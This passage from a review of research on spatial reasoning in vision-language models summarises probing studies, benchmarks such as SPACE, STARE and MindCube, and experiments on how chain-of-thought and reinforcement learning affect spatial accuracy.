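where u_left and u_right are the output layer's fixed vectors for the two words. The *Sophon* team measured the angle between this difference and the probe's direction *w*. It was between 81 and 88 degrees in every model, and two random directions would be about 90 degrees apart. What the probe found therefore had almost no direct influence on the choice of word.

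Probes can also mislead by picking up patterns that don't come from the picture. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026) adds controls for this, such as training the probe on shuffled labels and testing it without the proper visual input. The problem is smaller for *Sophon*, because its questions offer both directions and the wording can't reveal the answer.

The other evidence also has gaps. The team points out that the right word was always among a model's top ten candidates, even when the model chose wrongly. But the question lists the permitted words, so a model could rank them highly without looking at the picture. The coordinate lists also make the task easier. A model that reads 0.42 for a blue point and 0.52 for its red copy can find the direction by subtraction. It can notice that a rotated set doesn't line up just by seeing that the numbers differ, which doesn't show whether it could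 name the direction of the rotation.

The fine-tuning doesn't settle the question either, because the layers that mattered make up more than four-fifths of the model's language part. Training them may have taught them to make the comparison, or only to pass on a comparison they already made.

If the models had only lacked a general way to express what they saw, training on one kind of grid should have helped on the other. After training on Cartesian grids alone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 93.0% on them but 51.7% on polar grids, against 50.8% before. Its score on polar questions about direction fell from 51% to 26% because it answered with Cartesian words such as "left". Two other models gained 8.5 and 13.1 points on polar grids after the same training. Training on polar grids helped much more with Cartesian ones, raising scores by 22 to 50 points. The trained models also scored 11 to 30 points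 lower when the colours changed, so part of what they learned was tied to the look of the training images.

Rotation fits the team's conclusion worst. The encoder probes identified the direction of rotation only 57% to 78% of the time, so the encoders may lose some of the information at the start. After a thousand examples about rotation alone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 51% on direction and did worse on shifts than before. The team can't fully explain this, but it suspects that training data rarely describe rotations, just as captions rarely describe positions, and that models struggle to connect a continuous angle with two words for direction. It suggests testing with ordered points, which could show whether models fail to see a rotation or fail to name it. Much stronger models also have trouble with rotation, as the results for turned objects in *Same Space or Not* showed.

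### Counting coloured blocks

The *Sophon* team didn't probe the vectors that come out of the projector, but an October 2026 study of 3D reasoning did. It used objects made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks, each shown in two pictures taken from opposite sides. In one task, the model has to count the blocks of each colour. People got 93.3% of these questions completely right. The best of 16 models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 7.2%.

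The researchers looked inside Qwen3.5-27B, an open model that scored 3.0%. Probes recovered all the counts for 61.7% of the objects from the encoder and for 65.0% from the projector's output. The counts therefore reach the language part, and the researchers conclude that the model has difficulty using them. Fine-tuning only the language part raised the score to 68.6%, which supports this conclusion.

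The result depended on the probe, though. Simpler probes, which averaged the vectors of each picture and trained on 100 objects, recovered at most 3.5% of the full counts. The successful probes could pick out particular patches and trained on 800 objects, the same 800 used for fine-tuning. These probes may have learned to count from those examples, as the fine-tuned model did. In that case the pictures' vectors held the information needed for counting, but not the counts themselves.

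Two further experiments test reading the picture separately from reasoning about it. When the researchers laid out the same blocks as flat, separate tiles, Qwen3.5-27B's score rose from 3.0% to 52.4%. Most of the remaining errors came from confusing gold with yellow, so the model could count coloured objects but had trouble with the 3D views.

The fine-tuned model also had to say which colours were most common. It answered correctly 35.0% of the time from the pictures and 74.2% when given its own counts as text. For objects whose blocks it had counted perfectly, these figures were 40.8% and 99.4%. The model could reason from the counts, but learning to count blocks in pictures did not make it use those counts for a related question.

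### The same problem as a picture and as text

*Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPACE, a test built from tasks that psychologists use with people and animals. Nearly every task has two versions, one with pictures and one with grids of text characters. Of two models from 2024, GPT-4o averaged 40.1% with pictures and 65.2% with text, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 43.8% with pictures and 64.5% with text.

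Some of that difference comes from the tasks. The team warns that the text versions of three of them, including mental rotation, are much easier. In mental rotation, the pictures show 3D shapes turned in any direction, while the text shows flat patterns turned in a few fixed ways. The water-level task exists only as pictures. The remaining six tasks have closely matched picture and text versions. The human scores are for the picture versions, and people did about as well with text.

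| Task | People | GPT-4o, pictures | GPT-4o, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding symbols in a grid | 95.0 | 70.2 | 98.8 |
| Adding two grids of dots | 98.0 | 40.5 | 93.5 |
| Recalling the order in which boxes lit up | 100.0 | 68.0 | 82.5 |
| Searching boxes for hidden treasure | not given | 40.0 | 76.7 |
| Judging directions from another viewpoint | 80.0 | 26.5 | 55.5 |
| Finding a way through a maze | not given | 10.4 | 21.5 |

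On these six tasks, GPT-4o averages about 43% with pictures and 71% with text, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 49% and 71%. The models score 20 to 30 points lower with pictures even though the problems are nearly the same. Even with text, GPT-4o scores about 20 points below people on taking another viewpoint and fails to get through nearly four in five mazes.

Giving the maps as text did not help on one of the navigation tasks. The models followed a walk through an area, then had to say in which direction one landmark lay from another. GPT-4o scored 32.0% with a first-person view, 29.5% with map pictures and 28.7% with maps made of text characters. Guessing would score 25%. People scored about 83% with either kind of picture and 66.7% with text. Each map showed only a small area around the walker, so the models had to fit many pieces together, which newer models also find hard with photographs.

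Presenting a layout as text also affects how hard it is to read. A grid of characters puts vertical neighbours a whole row apart in the sequence, as image patches do, and people are less used to reading maps this way.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, compare text and pictures on newer models with a test called NeuroCognition. It adapts three psychological tests. In Raven's matrices, the model picks the pattern that completes a grid. In the search task, it opens boxes to find hidden tokens without reopening boxes for no reason. In card sorting, it has to discover an unstated rule, such as matching by colour, and notice when the rule changes. The search score is

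S = (tokens found / tokens hidden) × (1 − avoidable errors / valid guesses)

The table gives scores out of 100, with the harder versions of the search and card tasks.

| | Raven's, text | Raven's, pictures | Search, text | Search, pictures | Cards, text | Cards, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.0 | 27.9 | 100.0 | 63.1 | 81.5 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.5 | 40.0 | 100.0 | 79.3 | 77.6 | 80.5 |
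| Qwen3-VL-235B | 48.5 | 49.3 | 76.0 | 13.5 | 23.3 | 7.1 |

People average 81.4% on the picture version of Raven's matrices. The two leading models did much worse with pictures than with text on the matrices and the search, but about equally well with both on the cards, so pictures themselves are not the obstacle. A card shows a few shapes of one colour, which a model can easily put into words.

These comparisons are looser than those in SPACE. The text and picture versions of Raven's matrices are different sets of puzzles, so one set may be harder. The text version of the search task numbers the boxes, so models have to remember a list rather than places. The kinds of error are more informative. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 98.3 with text and 0.9 with pictures. It mostly failed by naming boxes that didn't exist, an average of 78 times per run, which is a failure to read positions in the picture.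 GPT-5 rarely did this and more often reopened boxes it had already found empty.

### Spatial reasoning without any pictures

Language models were weak at spatial problems before most of them could take images. *Are LLMs the Master of All Trades?* (Agrawal, 2023) compared analogical, spatial and moral reasoning in GPT-3 and ChatGPT. GPT-3 correctly completed 53% of 200 analogies, such as "citrus is to tangerine as dessert is to ___". It scored 55% on a true-or-false spatial task, where guessing gives 50%. The 53% is more impressive because guessing a missing word almost never works and the marking was strict. For example, GPT-3 lost a point for giving "quiet" as the opposite of "noisy" because the accepted answers were "silent", "dumb" and "mute".

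Agrawal's study is small, and Agrawal judged moral reasoning only by reading the answers. The spatial task asked whether a described shape continued a pattern, which is partly a test of spotting rules. ChatGPT also answered questions about a house it knew only from a description. It did well when the text gave the answer almost directly, and badly when it had to combine several steps. Agrawal attributed the weakness to the lack of visual information in training. Models that have since trained on billions of images still have this weakness, so the lack of visual information can't be the whole explanation.

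*Can Large Language Models Reason about the Region Connection Calculus?* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2024) tests language models on a formal system with eight relations between regions, such as touching, overlapping and lying inside. A typical problem combines two of them. For example, if a lake lies inside one country without reaching its border, and that country borders a second one, the lake must be entirely separate from the second country. Many combinations allow several relations, so the score is the overlap, from 0 to 1, between the model's list of possible relations and the correct list.

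Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of six models, scored 0.69 on these combinations, compared with 0.31 for guessing. When the researchers replaced the relations' names with made-up words such as "zorpin" but kept the definitions, its score fell to 0.58. All six models did worse with the made-up words, which suggests that they relied partly on remembering the published system instead of working from the definitions.

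Newer models still make mistakes about directions. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions* (2025) tested 28 models on compass directions in written scenarios, and even those trained to reason at length were not reliable on every question. *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that such models still got some combinations of directions wrong.

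*QSTRBench* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2026) is the broadest of these tests. Its 1,806 questions cover six systems for describing space and three for describing time, and it was run on 32 models, from large commercial ones to small open ones. All of them beat guessing, but none was right consistently. The easiest system was one about time with three relations (before, at the same moment and after), and the hardest was a spatial one with 22. The questions don't require seeing anything, so better use of visual information would not fix the errors. They are also much harder than telling left from right in a set of dots, which most of the open models could do after their language parts had some training on the pictures.

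## Does longer thinking or reinforcement learning close the gap?

Developers have improved models' reasoning mainly by training them to write out steps and rewarding correct final answers, and this may have widened the gap. Written steps suit deduction because a sentence like "there is enough cheese for two sandwiches" contains everything the next step needs. A sentence like "the chair faces the window" leaves out most of what a model needs to work out how the chair would look from the other side of the room. If so, reasoning training should help a lot with deduction and much less with rotation, viewpoint and motion.

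The reward itself may add to the problem. In GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning, each answer in a group of attempts at one question earns a reward rᵢ, often 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A program then computes

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where r̄ is the average reward of the group and σ its standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive Aᵢ more likely and the others less likely. With this simple reward, every step of an answer gets the same credit. If a model can only guess at a five-option spatial question, about one answer in five will be right by luck, and training will reinforce whatever reasoning came before it. Luck matters less in mathematics, where the answer is often a number that a model would rarely hit by guessing.

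### Longer answers on MMR-Life

In the MMR-Life paper, Li and colleagues plotted the accuracy of 14 models against their average response length. Each doubling in length went with roughly the same gain in accuracy. But the models that write the most also tend to be the strongest in other ways, and the plot can't separate the effect of length from those other strengths. Two open models, MiMo-VL-7B-RL and QVQ-72B-Preview, wrote very long answers and still scored poorly.

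Comparing one model with thinking on and off is a better test. Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better on all seven kinds of reasoning with its thinking mode on. It gained the most on causal reasoning, at 6.1 points, compared with 3.7 on analogy, 2.4 on temporal reasoning, 2.1 on deduction and 1.2 on spatial reasoning. Thinking therefore didn't especially help deduction, and it barely improved spatial reasoning.

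Li and colleagues compared prompts with and without chain of thought on models that lack a thinking mode. Chain of thought clearly helped with analogy but lowered scores on induction. They suggest that long reasoning only suits tasks that need step-by-step work, but this is hard to reconcile with the similarity between their analogy and induction questions.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

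Li and colleagues also compared three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL with VL-Rethinker, a series of models that another team made by training them further with GRPO. None of the training used MMR-Life questions. Both versions wrote a chain of thought. The scores are percentages.

| Model | | Analogy | Deduction | Spatial | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Before | 35.74 | 20.92 | 9.41 | 12.18 |
| | After | 40.49 | 28.72 | 13.73 | 11.81 |
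| 32B | Before | 42.78 | 50.00 | 15.69 | 16.24 |
| | After | 42.96 | 49.65 | 14.90 | 19.19 |
| 72B | Before | 55.46 | 52.13 | 12.94 | 23.80 |
| | After | 50.88 | 56.03 | 15.69 | 21.59 |

The gains follow the hypothesis only loosely. Averaged over the three sizes, deduction rose by 3.8 points, spatial reasoning by 2.1, and analogy and temporal reasoning by 0.1 each. Deduction gained most, as the hypothesis predicts, but nearly all of its gain came from the smallest and largest models. Spatial reasoning gained more than analogy, but every spatial score stayed below chance, with the 7B model going from about 24 to 35 right answers out of 255.

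Other models in the same paper weaken the case further. Reinforcement learning lowered the deduction scores of MiMo-VL-7B, R1-Onevision-7B and the 32B version of MM-Eureka by 0.4 to 2.5 points, but the 7B version of MM-Eureka scored 15 points higher on deduction than the Qwen model it came from. If reasoning training reliably taught deduction, the results would probably be more consistent.

Li and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to produce correct reasoning it could already produce some of the time. They had each original Qwen model answer every question eight times and used a separate scoring model to pick the best answer. On average, this did slightly better than reinforcement learning at all three sizes. It also raised the 7B model's spatial score to 13.33%, almost as much as the training did. Their explanation would account for why larger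 models gained less. It would also mean that the training can't do much for a model that almost never reasons correctly about space.

### Is a chain of thought better than a direct answer?

The untrained models in the table above also had to write a chain of thought, so the table doesn't show how they score when they answer directly. Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues tested direct answers too in *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (2026). They ran 17 models on 13 spatial tests. Other teams had trained eight of the models from Qwen2.5-VL-7B by reinforcement learning. These are some of the scores, in percent. Guessing on MindCube gives about 33%.

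| Model | Average of 13 tests | MindCube |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, direct answer | 62.68 | 35.11 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, chain of thought | 59.68 | 30.83 |
| VL-Rethinker-7B | 60.99 | 37.81 |
| ViGoRL-7B, trained for spatial tasks | 60.68 | 39.36 |
| TreeVGR-7B, trained for spatial tasks | 61.11 | 44.25 |
| Vision-G1 | 63.26 | 38.10 |

Six of the eight trained models scored higher than the original model did when the original wrote a chain of thought, but only Vision-G1 scored higher than the original did when it answered directly. Reinforcement learning had mostly reversed the drop in score from writing a chain of thought. Six of the eight also scored higher when they answered directly than when they reasoned in the format they were trained on.

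MindCube is an exception that Kancheti and colleagues don't discuss. Six of the eight trained models beat the original model's direct answers on it, with TreeVGR ahead of the original by 9 points. MindCube requires combining viewpoints, the skill the hypothesis predicts will improve least. But TreeVGR also fell from the original's 83.78% to 75.17% on the 3D part of CV-Bench, so its training shifted errors from one task to another more than it reduced them.

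Kancheti and colleagues then replaced every picture with a plain grey image and added the option "Cannot determine from the image", which was now the right answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose this option 76.4% of the time when answering directly, but only 43.4% of the time with a chain of thought. Vision-R1 and GThinker, two of the trained models, chose it less than 8% of the time. When asked where a cave was in relation to some trees, ViGoRL described a cave entrance at the bottom of the grey image and gave its coordinates. Caves are usually below trees, so inventing details like this will often produce the right answer on a real photograph.

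Commercial models scored only slightly lower with the chain-of-thought prompt. GPT-5, for example, scored 69.00% with it and 69.65% without it. But GPT-5 can use hidden reasoning with or without the prompt, so this comparison is weak evidence about whether thinking helps it.

Two tests from 2024 had already found the same pattern in older models. *Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced VSI-Bench, which has more than 5,000 questions about 288 videos of indoor scenes. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt lowered the average score of Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model then, by about 4%, although the same prompt raised its score on a general video test from 77.2% to 79.8%. Having it draft a plan and choose among several answers also lowered its score by about 4%, and taking a majority vote over five answers lowered it by 1.1%. Scores fell most, by 8% to 21%, on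 estimating the size of rooms and objects. They rose on questions about the order in which objects appear in the video, which is easy to keep in a list.

*An Empirical Analysis on Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Large Multimodal Models* (Shiri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Spatial-MM test, which includes questions that take at least two steps. On these questions, chain of thought lowered GPT-4o's score from 60.8% to 56.9%, LLaVA-1.5's from 49.0% to 39.2% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 49.0% to 33.3%, and raised GPT-4V's by 2 points. Nearly all these scores are exact fractions of 51, so they seem to come from 51 questions, although the set has 310. With so few questions, only Gemini's drop is large enough to be meaningful on its own. The faulty reasoning steps are more informative than the scores. Among the wrong answers, 91% had at least one faulty spatial step and about 10% had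 a faulty step of another kind, though two-thirds of all the steps were spatial.

### Why writing can make an answer worse

Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, studied 15 open models using questions with two options, such as which of two overlapping shapes is in front. On 2,850 of these questions, a short chain of thought lowered the scores of six out of eight models by 1.4 to 9.2 points and raised one model's score by 2.5 points.

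When Zhang replaced the reasoning with neutral prose of the same length and put it in a separate turn, every model stayed within 2.3 points of its direct answers, so the length of the text was not the cause. The models had not lost track of the picture either, since showing it again after the reasoning recovered at most 0.8 points.

What mattered was that the models stopped using the picture once they had described it. To show this, Zhang took 151 photographs with left-or-right questions and flipped each one into its mirror image, which reverses the right answer. The measure is

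image effect = P(original answer | original photo) − P(original answer | mirrored photo)

in percentage points, so 100 means that the answer always follows the picture and 0 means that it ignores it. For direct answers, the average over seven models was 69.6. Zhang then kept the model's own written reasoning about the original photograph, without its conclusion, and swapped in the mirrored one. The image effect fell to 3.4. In 125 cases the reasoning was already false for the original photograph, and the models never corrected it.

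A chain of thought on such a question therefore helps only if the sentence is more accurate than the direct answer would have been. Models got 3,014 questions about overlapping shapes right when answering directly but wrong after writing a chain of thought. In 57% of these cases, the chain ended in a false statement about the picture. In another 24%, it ended in a true statement from which the model drew the wrong conclusion, often because the question asked about the relation in reverse ("is the circle behind the square?" after "the square is in front"). When Zhang corrected the first claim wherever it was false, five of six models beat their direct answers by 14 to 35 points, while the sixth, Molmo, did 12 points worse. Most of the models could therefore reason from a correct sentence.

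Writing did have one benefit. Several models judged depth by assuming that whatever is lower in the picture is closer, and all 13 that Zhang tested for this assumption relied on it less after writing. But writing also made some models ignore good cues, such as which shape covers the other.

Six commercial models from 2026 did better in Zhang's tests. None lost accuracy by writing a description before answering, because their descriptions were as accurate as their direct answers. In the swap test, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon followed the new picture even when it contradicted what they had written. Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4 followed their own text instead, but Zhang ran these three with reasoning turned off, so the difference may come from hidden reasoning just before the answer. In a small trial, fine-tuning one open model taught it to check natural photographs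 again.

This removes one cause of the gap for the newest models, but the gap remains. Even at their highest reasoning settings, leading models correctly answered fewer than half of the viewpoint questions in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*.

### Pictures, maps and boxes as steps

If words are a poor medium for spatial steps, a better medium should help, and people use pictures well. *Unfolding Spatial Cognition* (Li, Bigverdi and colleagues, 2025) introduced STARE, a test of about 4,000 problems that are easier to solve by imagining changes than by describing them. In four of its tasks, people and models can be given pictures of the intermediate steps, but not of the result. Two tasks involve moving, turning and stretching flat or solid shapes. The third asks whether a flat pattern folds into a cube, and the fourth asks whether a set of pieces exactly fills a grid, as in a tangram. Each table cell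 gives the figure without the pictures, then with them. The last two tasks use F1 scores, on which guessing gives about 50.

| Task | People's score | People's time in seconds | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes | 95.0 → 97.0 | 17.1 → 11.1 | 71.2 → 82.7 | 81.8 → 87.7 |
| Solid shapes | 96.0 → 97.5 | 14.4 → 11.8 | 65.5 → 68.4 | 67.9 → 71.6 |
| Cube folding | 99.0 → 99.0 | 15.4 → 6.0 | 50.3 → 52.2 | 51.3 → 53.4 |
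| Tangrams | 87.5 → 94.0 | 28.9 → 17.1 | 52.5 → 51.5 | 55.3 → 53.2 |

The pictures saved people 7.5 seconds on average. The human figures come from only two undergraduates, but the time saved was large on every task. The models improved on shapes, where they were already well above chance, but stayed near chance on folding and tangrams, probably because GPT-4o couldn't read the pictures of folding. When asked whether a face had already folded, it was right 57.4% of the time. It scored 100% when shown the finished cube and 91.6% when shown the finished tangram.

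Descriptions of the steps in words did not change GPT-4o's score on cube folding, and they lowered its tangram score from 62.4 to 34.7, apparently because the model added up the areas of the pieces instead of checking whether they fit.

STARE also compared models with and without reasoning training. Overall, o1 scored 3.3 points higher than GPT-4o, but Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 2.5 points lower than the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) later tested GPT-5 on STARE. With one style of prompt, the intermediate pictures improved GPT-5's scores on all four tasks. With STARE's own prompts, they improved its scores only on cube folding and tangrams and lowered them on the shape tasks.

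A model can also make its own map. Yang and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro place the objects from a video on a 10 by 10 grid before it answered questions about which object was closer. Its accuracy rose from 46% to 56%. The test appears to have had 50 questions, so that gain is only about five answers. A correct map raised accuracy to 66%, and even a correct map on a finer grid raised it to only 78%. In the model's own maps, 64% of the distances between neighbouring objects were within one square of the true distance, but distances across the whole room were much less accurate.

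Bounding boxes are a simpler aid. On Spatial-MM's questions about one or two objects, GPT-4V's score rose from 52.2% to 63.8% when it also received the coordinates of the objects' boxes, as estimated by GPT-4o. On questions with several steps, boxes lowered all four models' scores at least slightly, while a list of the relations between objects, also written by GPT-4o, raised them. Boxes give only locations, so the model still has to work out the relations. Shiri and colleagues found the same difference within the simpler questions, where boxes helped more with one object and lists of relations helped more with two.

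### Rewarding the steps themselves

Work from 2026 combines these aids with reinforcement learning, so that training can reward a correct map or position as well as a correct final answer. This should reduce the problem of lucky guesses. Deng, Zhang and Qi (2026), in *Active Exploring like a Pigeon*, trained a model to keep a running map of objects' positions and directions and to write short Python expressions about how the objects relate. A program checks each expression, and correct ones earn a reward. The model scored 80.5% on MindCube. On the rotation questions it scored about 85%, which was 29.5 points above the best earlier method. However, Cai and colleagues' model had already reached 85.7% on MindCube through ordinary fine-tuning on spatial questions, so reinforcement learning isn't the only way to reach a high score.

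*SCOUT* (2026) also rewards intermediate steps, in a chain of thought that describes the 3D scene in a fixed structure. Its smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, improved by 16.85% on general spatial tests but by only 6.3% on complex ones, where models most need to improve. The 7-billion-parameter version beat GPT-4o, a 2024 model, by 4.28% on the general tests and by 0.87% on the complex ones.

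Other developers reward the model for finding objects in 3D. *Reinforcing Dual-Path Reasoning in Spatial Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a model that was first fine-tuned on about a million examples and then trained with reinforcement learning on about 200,000. It reports that the gains carried over well to other kinds of scene. *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models* (2026) explores a more direct approach, in which a model generates pictures as steps in its reasoning. Its seven tasks include mazes, the box-pushing game Sokoban and questions about positions in real photographs. The photographs are the hardest case, since a slightly wrong picture of a room could mislead a model as much as a false sentence. Generated pictures have already misled models on SpaceCast-Bench.

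### Do the gains carry over?

A model that has learned to reason about space should do better on spatial tests it wasn't trained for. The results so far are mostly discouraging for TreeVGR, ViGoRL, the specialised models on SpaceCast-Bench and the models fine-tuned on *Sophon*'s grids.

*OVO-S-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,680 questions about long first-person videos, showing them only the footage that comes before each question. Of 15 models fine-tuned for spatial reasoning or adapted to streaming video, 13 scored lower than the general models they were built on. The average loss was largest, at 6.1 points, on questions that need a map of the whole area. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 38 systems tested, scored 59.2%, compared with 92.2% for people.

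On the same test, among models with both thinking and non-thinking versions, thinking raised scores by 3.9 points on questions about things no longer in view, such as where the camera had been and in what order. It lowered scores by 1.0 point on questions about the current view. A model can write down the rooms it has passed through, but it has to judge from the current view whether a doorway is wide enough.

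Even then, the errors were often in the first description. Between 60% and 80% of the wrong answers that Li, Liu and colleagues traced came from spatial claims with no basis in the video. *From Perception to Simulation* (2026) introduces a test, MentalGrid, that could separate such errors from faulty reasoning. Its questions cover the same scene before any movement, partway through a sequence of movements and after the whole sequence. A model that fails the questions about the starting scene has misread it, and more thinking about the movements won't fix that.
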